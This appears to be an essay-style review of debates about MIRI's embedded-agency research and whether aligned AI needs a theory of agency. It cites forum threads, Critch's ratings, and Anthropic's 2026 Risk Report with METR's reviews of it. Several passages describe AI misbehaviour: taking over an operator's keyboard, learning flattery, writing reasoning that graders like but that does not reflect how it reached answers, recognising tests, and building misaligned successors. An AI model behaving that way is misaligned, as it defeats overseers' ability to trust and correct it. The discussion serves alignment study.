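Cole Wyeth, who has proved results about AIXI inside its environment, reopened the dispute with *We are confused about agency* (Wyeth, 2026), which LessWrong's *Agent foundations* topic page dates to 17 February 2026. The title is a common saying among agent foundations researchers, who usually offer it as a reason to delay advanced AI until mathematicians have done more work. Wyeth thinks it also signals membership in the research culture around MIRI. He is deeply involved in that culture himself. He works on the problems that Demski and Garrabrant described, and in July 2025 he published a post on embedded agents with unlimited computing power.

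Wyeth takes "we" to mean everyone, and thinks a person would need a lot of scholarship to know that everyone is confused. Statistics, economics, game theory, learning theory and other fields all study agency, and they share powerful concepts such as probability. It is hard for one person to learn enough of each to see how they connect, and Wyeth has not managed it yet. But he thinks existing knowledge is very likely enough to explain most of the necessary concepts. "Confused" suggests that people lack even the right concepts to begin, and he is about 65 per cent confident that this description is wrong.

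Wyeth compares agency to biological life. Life has general principles, such as evolution, and thermodynamics limits what any organism can do. It also has many mechanisms, some of which people understand much better than others. He thinks agency is similar. In his view, different agents face common problems and tend to solve them in similar ways, but nobody should expect one theory to cover all of agency.

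Wyeth does think people are confused about particular things, and he wants researchers to name the ones that matter for safety. One is what it would mean to build a learning system whose knowledge people can read. Another is corrigibility, or whether a system reliably allows others to correct it. He connects both to trust, since people need to understand an AI system in order to trust it, and a corrigible system has to trust people. He says most established research programmes already work on one such confusion. He names Kosoy and her colleague Alexander Appel as exceptions because they work directly on the general problem, and he thinks they are good enough at it to continue. LessWrong's topic page lists a new paper by Kosoy on sequence prediction from April 2026.

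A commenter asked Wyeth for a definition of an agent and gave him a long list of things to classify. He accepted a nematode worm, a dog and Amazon, called a thermostat a very weak agent at most, and rejected evolution by natural selection. He said it is sometimes useful to think of the United Kingdom as an agent. He regards agents as a loose cluster of things that learn and plan, and he doesn't think AI safety needs a sharper definition. Another commenter thought people get into trouble precisely when they try to make these intuitions rigorous, but that AI safety would lose a lot by not trying.

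### Anomalies, Darwin and limits

The first reply is almost certainly Ngo's, since Wyeth, in answering it, mentions its author's known rejection of Bayesianism, and another reader names "Richard and Tsvi" as critics. Ngo said that people already have a theory of agency, expected utility maximisation, and denied that the saying means otherwise. He thought that theory's anomalies suggest a much better one is waiting to be found. Researchers, in his view, should follow the clearest anomalies wherever they lead, without first asking which ones matter for safety. He argued that someone before Einstein could have wrongly defended the existing ideas of space and time by pointing to all the accurate equations that used them.

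Wyeth answered that expected utility works quite well for ideal agents, but that he saw no reason to expect an elegant theory of bounded ones. He suggested that different theories might describe different aspects of agency, with some connections between them but no final unification. He also thought the Einstein example supported his own advice, because Einstein was working on the specific problem of why the measured speed of light is the same however the observer is moving. Ngo then accepted that his view of how science progresses relied on there being a clean theory of bounded agents to find, and said he had not realised that this was their main disagreement.

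Another commenter tried to supply a reason to expect one. When a better theory replaces an older one, it usually reproduces the older theory's results in the cases where those were right, as relativity agrees with Newton at low speeds. A full theory of agents with a computing limit *b* should therefore turn into the theory of unlimited agents as *b* grows:

$$\lim_{b\to\infty}T_b=T_\infty$$

Wyeth replied that this only describes what a clean theory of bounded agents would have to look like if one existed. He is right, because a collection of unrelated methods could meet the same condition, just as many different series converge to π. The commenter did not dispute this, and said they had only meant that elegant unifying theories are not unique to physics.

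They also disagreed about what kind of problem AI safety is. Wyeth compared it to landing a person on the Moon, which engineers achieved by overcoming one obstacle after another. The commenter thought the field had only reached the rocket equation, the formula for how much speed a rocket gains from its fuel, and that most of the remaining work was scientific.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work on alignment, questioned Wyeth's confidence in the existing literature. He had searched several fields for the understanding he needed and found very little. He pointed out that biologists before Darwin also had a large literature with many shared concepts, so such a literature is poor evidence that a field understands its subject.

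Wyeth saw that this might be the crux. He replied that before Darwin, biologists could not even partly answer central questions such as where species come from, and he suspected that the understanding of agency is already more formal and unified than biology was in 1800. He added that Lamarck's explanation of adaptation was false but on the right track, and that because Lamarck was a contemporary of Darwin, there was only a short period in which someone could have mistaken a partial theory for a good one. But that period lasted fifty years, from 1809, when Lamarck published his theory and Darwin was born, to the publication of *On the Origin of Species* in 1859.

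Benson-Tilsen added that a biologist could have felt the confusion was over once Linnaeus had classified the known species. Yet even in 1900, biologists had no idea of the networks through which genes switch one another on and off. Benson-Tilsen thought people in this position go wrong by failing to imagine how poor their concepts will look after the next discovery. This is a fair warning, but it applies to every science at any time, so it can't show that our understanding of agency in particular is missing something large.

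When Benson-Tilsen asked what the existing fields could explain, Wyeth said someone who mastered them could explain agency about as well as evolution and genetics explain biology, or perhaps slightly worse. Benson-Tilsen called this a low bar, and both agreed it was not enough for alignment. Wyeth was willing to say that people are confused about alignment, which he considered a narrower and more useful statement.

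Benson-Tilsen and Wyeth still disagreed about where to look for the missing concepts. Benson-Tilsen thought the concepts needed for alignment were central to what a mind is, because a mind that can change itself may discard some of its parts, and researchers need to know which parts will last before they can say anything important about its behaviour. Wyeth thought it was a strategic mistake to look for the core of "what a mind is" in order to find the core of "what trust is". He pointed out that programmers can write programs they can verify, even though no method can verify every program. Benson-Tilsen granted that researchers may not need to understand most possible minds.

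### Changed views and possible evidence

By autumn 2025 Ngo had reversed his position, writing in a comment under Altair's essay that he now basically endorsed something very close to what he had called rationality realism. In 2018 he had used sociology as an example of a subject unlike physics, but he now thought that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he adds that the principles of agency are "scale-free", so evidence about economies and governments can improve technical work on alignment. He expects the new theory to replace expected utility maximisation, so he is not returning to MIRI's original starting point.

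Wyeth has also changed his view. The more he studied rationality, the better he thought existing work was at describing agents, and he wrote his essay partly to anticipate further changes of mind in that direction. The essay is part of his series *Meta-theory of rationality*, which asks whether a theory that helps people build agents should also help them describe agents or become better ones. Participants in the 2018 dispute often failed to separate these uses. Ngo's early examples were mostly about describing humans and animals, while Shah wanted to know what a theory would do for people building AI.

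None of these changes followed from a decisive result, and the two sides have had few observations to argue over. Altair, who researches agent foundations, wrote in August 2025 that it was hard to think how experiments would be relevant to his work. An anonymous critic replied that humans and current AI models are both somewhat agent-like, and that a theory with no implications for either is unlikely to hold for the first dangerous systems. Altair answered that he did intend to test his ideas against reality, but that after a little over three years he had no theory that made strong claims, and he would not be surprised to need a few more years. Only a small number of people have searched, and only for a short time, so the lack of a theory so far is weak evidence about whether one exists.

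Under the same essay, Wyeth wrote that he had expected a large language model to be fairly good at predicting sequences drawn from the distribution behind Solomonoff induction, without any special training, because it learns from examples in a prompt in a way that resembles Solomonoff induction. Experiments apparently confirmed this prediction. Peter Bloem also found that training a model on a similar artificial task first made it better at predicting ordinary text.

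Wyeth calls the connection very loose. Still, an old ideal theory predicted something about systems that nobody had derived from it. This supports his claim that existing theory explains more than people assume, but it does not support the idea that a better theory remains to be found. Nostalgebraist could also object that a model may behave like the ideal without working the same way.

The strongest support for Ngo's present view would be a principle discovered in one kind of agent, such as a company, and then used to make a precise and surprising prediction about another, such as an AI system. A single idea that solved both the five-and-ten problem and the problem of learning without the true hypothesis would also support his view, as well as the sequence's claim that its problems are one subject. Wyeth's view would be better supported if researchers worked out corrigibility and readable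 knowledge separately and the solutions had little in common. To change Shah's mind about usefulness, a theory would probably need error bounds that hold for real trained networks and are narrow enough to rely on.

Mathematicians might settle part of the question without experiments. Under Ngo's essay, a commenter who used to agree with Kosoy described a "crisis of faith" because algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The commenter's example was multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers. The school method takes about *n*³ steps for *n*-by-*n* matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it repeatedly reduces the total to about *n*^2.81. Later methods are even faster for very large matrices, but far more complicated. If intelligence is like this, the best agents may have no simple description.

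Kosoy replied that there may be either a best method simple enough for people to find or an endless series of better and more complicated ones. She thought mathematicians could probably prove which is true, and expected the same to hold for intelligence. A proof that better agents need ever longer programs would disappoint anyone hoping for an elegant design, but it would itself be a simple general fact about intelligence.

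## Whether aligned AI requires a theory of embedded agency

A clean theory of embedded agents could exist and still not be needed to build safe AI. Demski and Garrabrant gave only their opinion on whether it is needed, and other researchers have mostly argued about it in comment threads. One of the most useful threads, from July 2020, is under a LessWrong post that divided alignment research into three types: deconfusion (MIRI's word for replacing muddled concepts with clear ones before trying to build anything), "good enough" alignment for systems short of superintelligence, and alignment for superintelligent systems.

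The post's author estimated that a person-year of practical, "good enough" work helps align a superintelligence only 0.15 times as much as a person-year of deconfusion. The author expected practical work to help mostly by giving theorists data. For example, experiments in making neural networks cope with unfamiliar inputs might reveal something about robustness in general. Rohin Shah disagreed with the estimate. He also thought some of the things people are confused about could be irrelevant to alignment, and tentatively suggested that embedded agency was one of them.

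### Evolution as a counterexample

The author replied with a list of things that might go wrong if developers built an AI without understanding embedded agency. The AI might be unable to modify itself safely. It might not grasp that others could kill, damage or change it. Its certainty that nothing could harm it might make its view of physics too rigid, so that it would misjudge its situation if the world turned out to be strange, such as a simulation. If it met very intelligent aliens, it might lose to them because it could not imagine anyone predicting its actions. Any AI it built would have the same blind spot. The author was unsure about the inherited blind spot and even less sure about the claim about physics.

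The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Existing theories of rational agency describe agents that stand outside their world.
2. If developers have no better theory, the AI they build will also reason as if it stood outside its world.
3. A powerful AI that reasons this way will make disastrous mistakes about itself.
4. Developers therefore need a better theory before they build powerful AI.

Shah asked why none of this applied to humans. Evolution had no theory of embedded agency, yet it produced humans, who seem to manage reasonably well as embedded agents. That is a counterexample to step 2. Shah accepted something close to step 3, since he agreed that an AI system must not ignore that it is embedded. But he did not accept that the people building it must first resolve their own confusion about embedded agency.

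The author called this a very good argument and gave up the claim about inherited blind spots. Humans understand embedded agency imperfectly, so if the claim were true, nothing they built could understand it, and a good long-term future would be impossible. The author thought people could ignore that possibility, because nothing they did would matter if it were true. This is a reason to act as though the claim is false, not evidence against it. Shah's example is better evidence. Evolution has no understanding, yet it produced humans, who understand a little, so a process can produce something that understands more than the process does.

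The author still did not see how to prepare an AI for very atypical cases of being modified, by itself or by its surroundings, such as when the AI is nearly omnipotent. Developers could use something like an evolutionary search to select AIs that cope with typical cases, because the training data can include those. The author also found it plausible that researchers would need to understand embedded agency better before they could design a procedure for an AI to learn it. For superintelligent agents, the author still basically believed that nothing short of proofs would be enough.

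This worry rested partly on MIRI's own difficulties. MIRI had started with the simplest case, an agent that knows nearly everything and all the logical consequences of what it knows, and even there the theories broke down under strange enough conditions. The author inferred that a system trained by a naive procedure would probably break down too. This inference is weak, because the agent in the five-and-ten problem fails by acting on proofs about itself, and a trained system that doesn't work that way need not share the flaw. The point about training data is better, because nobody can include examples of a situation that has never occurred and that they can't foresee, and this would hold even if MIRI had never found a paradox.

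Shah had another reason for not worrying about near-omnipotent systems: he expected AI to make important decisions long before it became that powerful, and thought it should by then be doing all the work of aligning later systems. If a theory turned out to be necessary, those systems could develop it. The author objected that a badly misaligned AI too weak to cause a catastrophe might build a misaligned successor that was strong enough to cause one. Shah agreed that people would need a strong guarantee that the earlier systems were aligned. The disagreement then shifted from near-omnipotent systems to AI good enough to take over alignment research, and the two did not settle whether ordinary methods could provide that guarantee for such an AI.

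### Coping without keeping a designer's goals

Shah's example is good evidence about competence. People know they can be hurt, and they lock their doors, take medicine and avoid important decisions when tired. Most of the dangers on the author's list are failures of this kind of competence. Developers already have commercial reasons to fix these failures, because a system that can't take account of its own hardware is a worse product. Such a system is also easier to stop, because an AI that didn't understand that people could switch it off would have no reason to prevent them.

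Alignment also requires that the system keep the goals its designers intended, and evolution's record on this is poor. Natural selection has no intentions, but it favours whatever leaves more descendants, which is the closest thing to a designer's goal in the comparison. Yet many people use contraception. They can do so because they understand that their bodies are physical objects they can alter, which is the understanding Shah's argument credits them with. Engineers would call a system misaligned if it used knowledge of its own workings to avoid the task they had selected it for, however well it coped.

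Humans also do worse with atypical modifications than with typical ones. Their ancestors were often injured, and people generally learn to protect a wounded leg. But many people who take heroin, which their ancestors never encountered and which acts directly on the brain's reward system, end up pursuing something they did not want before. This fits what the author said about unusual cases. Humans provide almost no evidence about safe self-modification, the first danger on the list, because nobody has yet been able to rewrite their own brain.

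Evolution also continued even though most species that ever existed have died out. Developers, however, may not get another attempt after a serious failure by a very powerful system.

None of this repairs the original argument, which shows that blind selection does not reliably pass on the goal it selects for but leaves open whether a theory of embedded agency is the remedy. Unlike evolution, developers can choose the training examples, test a system in situations they invent, examine its internal workings and retrain it if they dislike what they find. Dog breeders had much cruder tools and no theory of agency, and they still produced animals far more cooperative than wolves, though the comparison is limited because breeders were always more intelligent than their dogs.

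Shah's argument is therefore a strong reply to the idea that developers need a theory of decisions or of world-models to build a system that can decide and learn, but it is weaker against the sequence's sections on robust delegation and subsystem alignment, where the danger is a competent system with the wrong goals.

### What it means for a human to want something

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, defended the research on different grounds in the same thread. He granted that the dangers on the list, especially self-modification, might matter, but none of them was his main reason for studying embedded agents. He thought the research was mainly useful for talking about humans. He argued that anyone who wants to point an AI at human values needs a coherent account of what it means for a system that is part of its environment, such as a person, to want things. He did not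 consider evolution a counterexample, because it never had to specify what humans want.

Wentworth had made the case at length in *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* (Wentworth, 2019). In its first example, an AI tries to work out what its operator wants from what the operator types. Now and then a cat walks across the keyboard, and the AI treats the result as an instruction. Programmers add a filter for cats, but it also removes some confusing but important messages from the operator. Worse, the AI could take control of the keyboard and type its own instructions. Voice recognition would work slightly better but would eventually run into similar trouble. Wentworth argues that no physical thing corresponds exactly to a human's output channel, so making the AI uncertain about where the channel is doesn't help.

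A dualistic model hides this difficulty because it assumes that all of an agent's choices pass through a single channel. If the AI models its operator as another Alexei, the video game player in "Embedded Agency" whose controller carries all his choices, it will be wrong about the operator in the same way that AIXI is wrong about itself.

The other examples cover all four of the sequence's subproblems. A person may enjoy a meal less after giving up another that was nearly as good, and many people resent being forced into something they would have chosen anyway. Their values depend on options they did not take, so an AI that respects those values needs some account of action counterfactuals. It also has to handle value drift. If someone makes a binding promise at 20 and regrets it at 50, the AI must decide which self to serve, which is a problem of robust delegation within one life. People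 who play mindless games while wishing they were working have subsystems with conflicting goals. Nobody has preferences about quantum fields, although the things people do care about are ultimately made of them.

Drinking is the hardest of Wentworth's cases. People often drink to lose their inhibitions, so their sober selves have chosen to let their drunk selves decide for an evening. This complicates the seemingly sensible rule that an AI should ignore what people decide while drunk. People may also drink to have an acceptable excuse for what they already wanted to do, sincerely regret it the next day under social pressure, and do it again a week later. Wentworth asks where the person's values are in all this. He wanted researchers to work on the shared cause of such questions rather than answer them one at a time, because he thought separate patches would produce a tangle.

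One of the sequence's authors replied that they had deliberately avoided mentioning AI in most of the cartoon, implying it only by drawing a robot. They had first presented it in roughly its final form at a 2018 summer programme, on the night before a workshop about human reasoning, so that participants would notice the parallels. Wentworth's reading was therefore close to something the authors had in mind, though they wrote little about it in the published text.

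Another commenter suggested that every example came down to a question of the form "what is X?", such as what a person's values are or what counts as manipulating someone. Wentworth partly agreed, but he thought the real task was to find mathematics for an intuition that already works, as game theory did for strategic behaviour and information theory did for information. His rule of thumb was that if a kind of intuitive reasoning works in practice, some formal framework can probably capture it. This puts him on one side of the dispute over whether a clean theory exists. His examples, like Kosoy's in that dispute, are all cases in which the search succeeded.

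His examples show convincingly that "do what the human wants" is not a complete specification. They do not show that developers need a complete one, and Shah thought developers did not.

### Whether common sense is enough

Shah summarised Wentworth's post for his newsletter and discussed it with him in the comments. He agreed that many problems in learning human values arise because humans are embedded, and that progress on embedded agency would help anyone seeking a formal account of those values. But he did not think a formal account was necessary. He argued that developers would build machine-learning systems with common sense because useful tasks require it, and that common sense already deals with most or all of Wentworth's cases. For example, a human assistant who sees a line of random letters and a cat on the desk does not need a theory of output channels to guess that the cat typed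 them.

In Shah's view, developers would still have to ensure that the AI used common sense when interpreting instructions and that it was not trying to deceive them. He thought instructions in ordinary language would probably solve the first problem, and he considered the second mostly independent of human embeddedness.

Wentworth answered that people's ability to solve these problems does not tell them how to build the same ability into a machine. Shah thought machines could learn it, because common sense does not seem to be innate (toddlers often take things too literally and grow out of it) and because it improves predictions. For example, someone who hears "they gave me a million packets of hot sauce" will better guess how many are in the bag by not taking the number literally. Shah added that if machine learning could not produce common sense, it would not produce very powerful AI either.

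Wentworth then objected that an AI may learn whatever common sense helps it achieve its objective, but if that objective refers to the keyboard, the AI has no reason to prefer the human's typing to the cat's, even if it can tell them apart. Shah agreed that this applied to an AI that maximises an explicit objective of that kind, but said the hope was to train systems that don't work that way. Developers would train an AI to respond to instructions with actions that people approve of, and it might learn to predict what a person would think of an action and choose accordingly.

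Wentworth replied that the most accurate predictor of this data would simulate a human at a keyboard in detail, including the mistakes. It would learn what people type, which is not always what they want. Suppose that in 97 of 100 training cases the human approves what they wanted, and in the other three they approve something else through haste or misunderstanding. An AI that predicts what people want will match 97 approvals, but one that predicts which button they will press can match all 100, so every further round of training for accuracy slightly favours the second AI.

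Shah did not expect training to produce the second AI, because simulating a person in a room in detail is much more complicated and takes much more computation than making a decent guess at what the person wants. He stressed that this was an empirical prediction. He said that the approach was not a good solution in theory, that nobody could know in advance that it would work, and that it would fail if capabilities increased without limit, because the most accurate predictor would have the problem Wentworth described. Wentworth said he agreed with all of that.

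Their agreement is more informative than most of the disputes about the sequence. Both expected the method to fail in the limit but accepted that it might work for some range of systems below it. They could not say how wide that range is. In the example, the AI that predicts wants gets three fewer approvals but uses far less computing power. As computing power becomes more plentiful, that saving matters less relative to the three lost approvals.

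Part of Shah's prediction has come true. Current language models interpret vague instructions sensibly most of the time, and no one had to formalise human values to achieve this. Deception, the other problem he identified, is still unsolved.

### Critch's ratings

Another way to judge the need for a theory is to compare it with the alternatives. Andrew Critch, one of the mathematicians who developed logical induction, compared ten areas of AI research in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). He scored each area out of ten on how much new contributions would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He also scored how much a person worried about such risks would learn from studying the area, and how neglected it was. He called the scores entirely subjective.

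| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the workings of AI models readable (interpretability) | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Methods for combining many people's preferences (computational social choice) | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Interaction between humans and robots | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Limiting side effects | 4 | 4 | 5 |
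| **Agent foundations** | **3** | **8** | **8** |
| Training several agents together | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Coping with unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Agent foundations came seventh for helpfulness, with a score of 3, and first for both educational value and neglect. Critch called the subject key to the foundations of AI safety and ethics, but he also thought people could misuse it. A very good theory of how humans decide might help advertisers control public opinion, or help someone build a powerful decision-making system that is incompatible with human survival. He therefore did not consider arbitrary contributions especially helpful, but thought work aimed at real ethical problems could be extremely helpful. One commenter was surprised that so much reasoning lay behind the score, and pointed out that readers cannot tell from the table whether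 an area does little or does both good and harm.

Critch also gave a numerical reason to study agents closely. Society will soon contain huge numbers of them, so even very rare failures add up. Suppose some type of operation involving AI happens a million times, and each time there is a probability *p* that it does not cause a catastrophe. To be just 55 per cent sure that all of them are safe, people need

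$$p^{1{,}000{,}000}=0.55,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx 0.9999994$$

This resembles the demand for proofs in the 2020 thread, but the calculation is less decisive than it looks, because copies of one model share the same strengths and flaws, so a long run of safe operations is a reason to expect the next to be safe. Critch acknowledged, however, that an operation may be safe the first thousand times, in a controlled setting, and then become unsafe because the setting has changed.

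His scores give only limited support to Shah's side. About half of his motivation for writing was a concern that alignment research usually considers one person and one AI system, whereas he expected the danger to come from many people and systems interacting. He held this against most technical alignment work, and he gave a 1 to learning people's preferences, the area closest to Shah's own research at the time. He valued agent foundations mainly as a way to question the assumptions, including faulty ones, behind everyone's approach to safety. A researcher could accept that and still expect to build safe systems without a finished theory.

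Critch estimated that MIRI was making around half of the world's progress in agent foundations, and two university groups much of the rest. He predicted that the area would still score 7 for neglect in 2030, which looks reasonable given MIRI's later turn to policy.

### Training on fixed data

A later commenter on LessWrong argued that a particular way of training AI avoids the problem of embedded agency altogether. Another reader, who knew the sequence well, could not see the connection and asked what the commenter meant by the problem. The reader was using the sequence's definition, while the commenter meant the more specific problem that no one can draw a boundary that an AI cannot breach or manipulate. An AI that learns from people's reactions can influence those reactions, and therefore its own training data. Goodhart's law then applies with more force, because the AI can enlarge the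 errors in the measure it is learning from.

The commenter's solution was pretraining from human feedback, which builds human preferences into the text a language model first learns from. Developers select all the data in advance and feed it to the model in batches, so the model can't choose which parts to learn or alter what comes next. The commenter thought this creates a real boundary between the AI's values and the people it learns them from, and instils good intentions before the AI is capable enough to interfere.

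Training on live feedback can have a very different effect from training on fixed data. Suppose one in ten of a model's answers flatters the user, raters slightly prefer flattery, and each round of training on their ratings multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by 1.2. About 41 per cent of its answers are flattering after ten rounds, and about 81 per cent after twenty. A model trained on a fixed collection in which one answer in ten is flattering has no such feedback loop, and will tend to flatter about one time in ten.

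But the boundary lasts only until training ends. Once people use the model, its answers affect what they believe and write, and some of that writing will end up in the data for later models. Fixed data also contains the mistakes of the people who wrote it, so Wentworth's objection about learning what people type still applies. And a model can learn the wrong goal even from data it never influenced, which is a problem that "Embedded Agency" raises about subsystems.

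The premise also no longer describes how companies build AI. After the first stage of training on text, developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which people or automatic graders score the model's attempts at tasks and the model is adjusted according to the scores. The model's own behaviour therefore determines much of what it learns from. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had helped to award the sequence its prize in 2019, pointed to one consequence in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on a risk report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. One of its headings describes the models' written reasoning as exposed to grading pressure "quite a lot". Under that pressure, a model can learn to write reasoning that graders like, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. The fixed-data argument may be right about a method that developers could use,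 but it gives little reassurance about the systems they are building.

### Low risk from limited models

Developers have now built very capable systems without a theory of embedded agency. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the company's models as of 15 July 2026, when the most capable was an unreleased system slightly stronger overall than Claude Mythos 5. None of the report's eight main claims is about a general theory of agents. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately designed training to go wrong, an examination of the training it actually used, and tests of the finished models. Other claims concern what the models could do in secret and how well safeguards would limit the harm.

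Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, though only as a best guess, and based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards or alignment training. They thought the evidence was far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. A heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) similarly describes the outcome as questioning the methodology while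 affirming that the risk is low.

This finding does not favour either side. Shah holds that ordinary methods can align the systems that matter, and low risk would support his view if those methods were the reason for the low risk. His opponent in the 2020 thread predicted failures in nearly omnipotent systems facing situations unlike their training, and had no reason to expect a catastrophe from models too limited to cause one. If such models are 90 per cent likely to be low-risk under both views, observing that they are does not change the odds between the two.

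The review does count against stronger versions of both positions. These models write software and use computers, which is evidence against the view that AI built without the theory could not function in the world at all. The view that practical methods had already solved alignment is hard to reconcile with outside reviewers giving most of the credit to the models' limitations. Mowshowitz describes a similar division in views of Anthropic. He thinks the company looks very good if the problems are hard but its approaches can solve them, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond those approaches.

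Better evidence would have to come from systems that could cause a catastrophe if they were misaligned, and it would have to show why they don't cause one. Good behaviour in tests is only part of that evidence. Anthropic says its assessment is limited partly because models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and because their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. The 2020 post raises roughly the same concern about sudden change, that a system could cope with every case in its training and then meet one that was not there.

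The systems Shah had in mind, which would align their own successors, may not be far off. In November 2026, METR reviewed another part of the same assessment, on AI that automates AI research, this time with access to extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

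## Whether the sequence offers a path to solutions

Someone who accepts that developers need a theory of embedded agency may still doubt that the sequence helps anyone find one. It lists problems and explains why the obvious fixes fail, but offers no solutions. Demski and Garrabrant never promised any, and the abstract of their paper version calls it an "informal survey of obstacles". Readers can object that the research is too abstract and has no clear direction. Garrabrant answered this objection by comparing his work to basic science. A colleague, apparently Rob Bensinger of MIRI, argued that embeddedness is a clue to what is wrong with current ideas about reasoning.

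### Curiosity and strategy

In the closing post, MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities*, Demski and Garrabrant express a general worry that developers will build powerful systems with confused basic concepts. In most cases they don't try to match a research problem with a specific way AI could go wrong, though that would be the simplest defence of the work. They are not worried that a real system will cause trouble by being "too Bayesian", and they certainly don't expect anyone to write an AI in second-order logic.

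Demski and Garrabrant therefore treat the problems in the post as an intellectual puzzle, and their reason is practical. They argue that researchers who think only about strategy are tempted to build on whatever shaky premises are available because they want a definite plan, while curious researchers go to the parts they find confusing and recheck their assumptions. They add that curiosity is not their ultimate reason for choosing these problems, and that most people who work on them do so because of the danger from AI.

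This is sensible advice about how to do research, but it is little help in choosing a subject, since many subjects are confusing. That choice depends on the authors' judgement that this confusion is central, which the post states without argument.

The post also mentions that evolution produced human brains by brute-force search, without any understanding of these problems. Shah later used the same fact to argue that developers don't need a theory. Demski and Garrabrant conclude instead that a search can produce a mind that nobody understands, and they want future developers to depend less on search and on trial and error.

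### Reasoning forward

A reader asked Garrabrant what percentage of the alignment problem embedded agency represents, and what the other major parts are. Garrabrant led MIRI's agent foundations team and did not want people to read his answer as an official justification of its work, so he gave no percentage and described only how the research differs in method from other alignment work.

Garrabrant compared agent foundations to science and the rest of alignment research to engineering. He said that most alignment researchers reason backwards from the goal. They make a plan for building safe AI, look for what is wrong with it, and try to fix that. His team reasons forwards from what it already knows, and tries to understand enough that the problem starts to look easier. He admitted that this may seem the wrong way round, because agent foundations deals with superintelligent agents while other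 researchers study present-day systems.

He illustrated the difference with a story by Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher. Garrabrant had given Hubinger a puzzle about a fixed number of very simple robots that can talk only to nearby robots and have to find their way through any possible maze. Hubinger proposed a solution, looked for a maze that would defeat it, repaired the solution, and repeated these steps. Garrabrant's own approach was to prove everything he could about the robots until one of his results was a solution. He thought the story did not quite capture his approach to AI but could not think of a better one.

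Garrabrant concluded from this that his research is more likely to help if powerful AI is still a long way off, because it is an early step in a long effort. He also concluded that it should remain useful even if the field changes greatly. On the other major parts of alignment, he replied that he was trying to find out what they are.

The maze story also shows a weakness in the comparison, because the puzzle has a clear test of success and nobody has one for understanding agents. The test is whether the robots can get through every maze, so someone who proves things in no particular order will recognise a solution on reaching it. Garrabrant's own criterion for understanding agents, that the problem should start to seem easier, depends on the researchers' judgement.

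Altair defends the same style of research with the example of Alan Turing, whose 1936 paper founded the theory of computation. In Altair's view, Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers, and was not doing mathematics for its own sake. Altair also seriously doubts that Turing overcame any difficulties in the paper by running experiments. The example shows that theory can come long before engineering. But Turing was also answering a definite question. David Hilbert had asked for a general procedure to decide whether any mathematical statement is provable, and Turing proved that there is none. Parts of the sequence have a similarly definite target. For example, a mathematician could recognise a proof that some bounded agent learns well even when the true hypothesis is not among those it considers. The goal "Understand Emmy as well as Alexei" is much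 vaguer.

Another defence on the forums is that agent foundations researchers are like climate scientists, who usually enter the field to reduce harm but spend their time trying to understand how the climate behaves. This describes their motives fairly, but climate scientists, unlike agent foundations researchers, can check their models against the next decade's temperatures.

### Embeddedness as a clue

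The other defence comes from a discussion in 2021. In *Attempted Gears Analysis of AGI Intervention Discussion* (2021), Zvi Mowshowitz had tried to list Yudkowsky's views on AI risk as 42 claims, including that agent foundations and similar mathematical approaches seem to be dead ends. Mowshowitz had inferred this claim from Yudkowsky's remarks and warned that he might have conflated different things.

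Mowshowitz agreed with 37 of the claims, but not with this one. He worried that MIRI had abandoned agent foundations too quickly. He said the work would probably achieve nothing and look stupid, but might matter more than anything else. It is hard for any group to keep working under those conditions. He still thought the work was a great use of resources, because every plan for surviving advanced AI already relied on some surprising breakthrough.

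In the comments, someone who had followed the subject for a decade asked whether anyone had explained concretely how solving agent foundations would help with alignment. The commenter knew the comparison with rocket science and the general argument for clearing up confusion, but could not remember seeing anyone attempt a detailed explanation. They were not claiming that the work was useless.

The reply, apparently Bensinger's, gave an example that its writer had just made up. Developers now leave most of the design of an AI to gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts a neural network in small steps to improve its score. The result is a complicated, alien system that nobody could have built by hand. With a better formal model of embedded agents, developers might learn more about how optimisation works. They could then do more of the design themselves and build systems that are easier to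 understand. They could see what a system was aiming at and which subjects it was thinking about, and limit how much effort it put into each subject.

This explanation connects the research directly to a solution, which *Embedded Curiosities* mostly declined to do, but one step is weak. Understanding optimisation better would not by itself give developers a way to build competitive systems with less of it. Since 2021, companies have instead come to rely more on automatic training, including reinforcement learning. The explanation would be more convincing if someone had used ideas from agent foundations to design by hand even a small system that normally requires a search.

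The commenter liked the answer but was surprised by it, having thought the aim was to find a formalism in which agents would not behave wildly once they started interacting with themselves. Bensinger, if he wrote the reply, said that the agenda "isn't just about embedded agency". In his view, the sequence collects many anomalies and contradictions in our understanding of reasoning and decisions, and points out that most of them involve an agent being part of its world. Embeddedness matters because it links these anomalies. He argued that if standard models break as soon as an agent has to reason about itself, they were probably wrong all along, and a better model might make many things about alignment clearer. He even thought the problems might be surprisingly tractable, because one deep insight could solve several together. He described himself as a non-researcher watching from a distance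 and said that Garrabrant might disagree.

### What would count as failure

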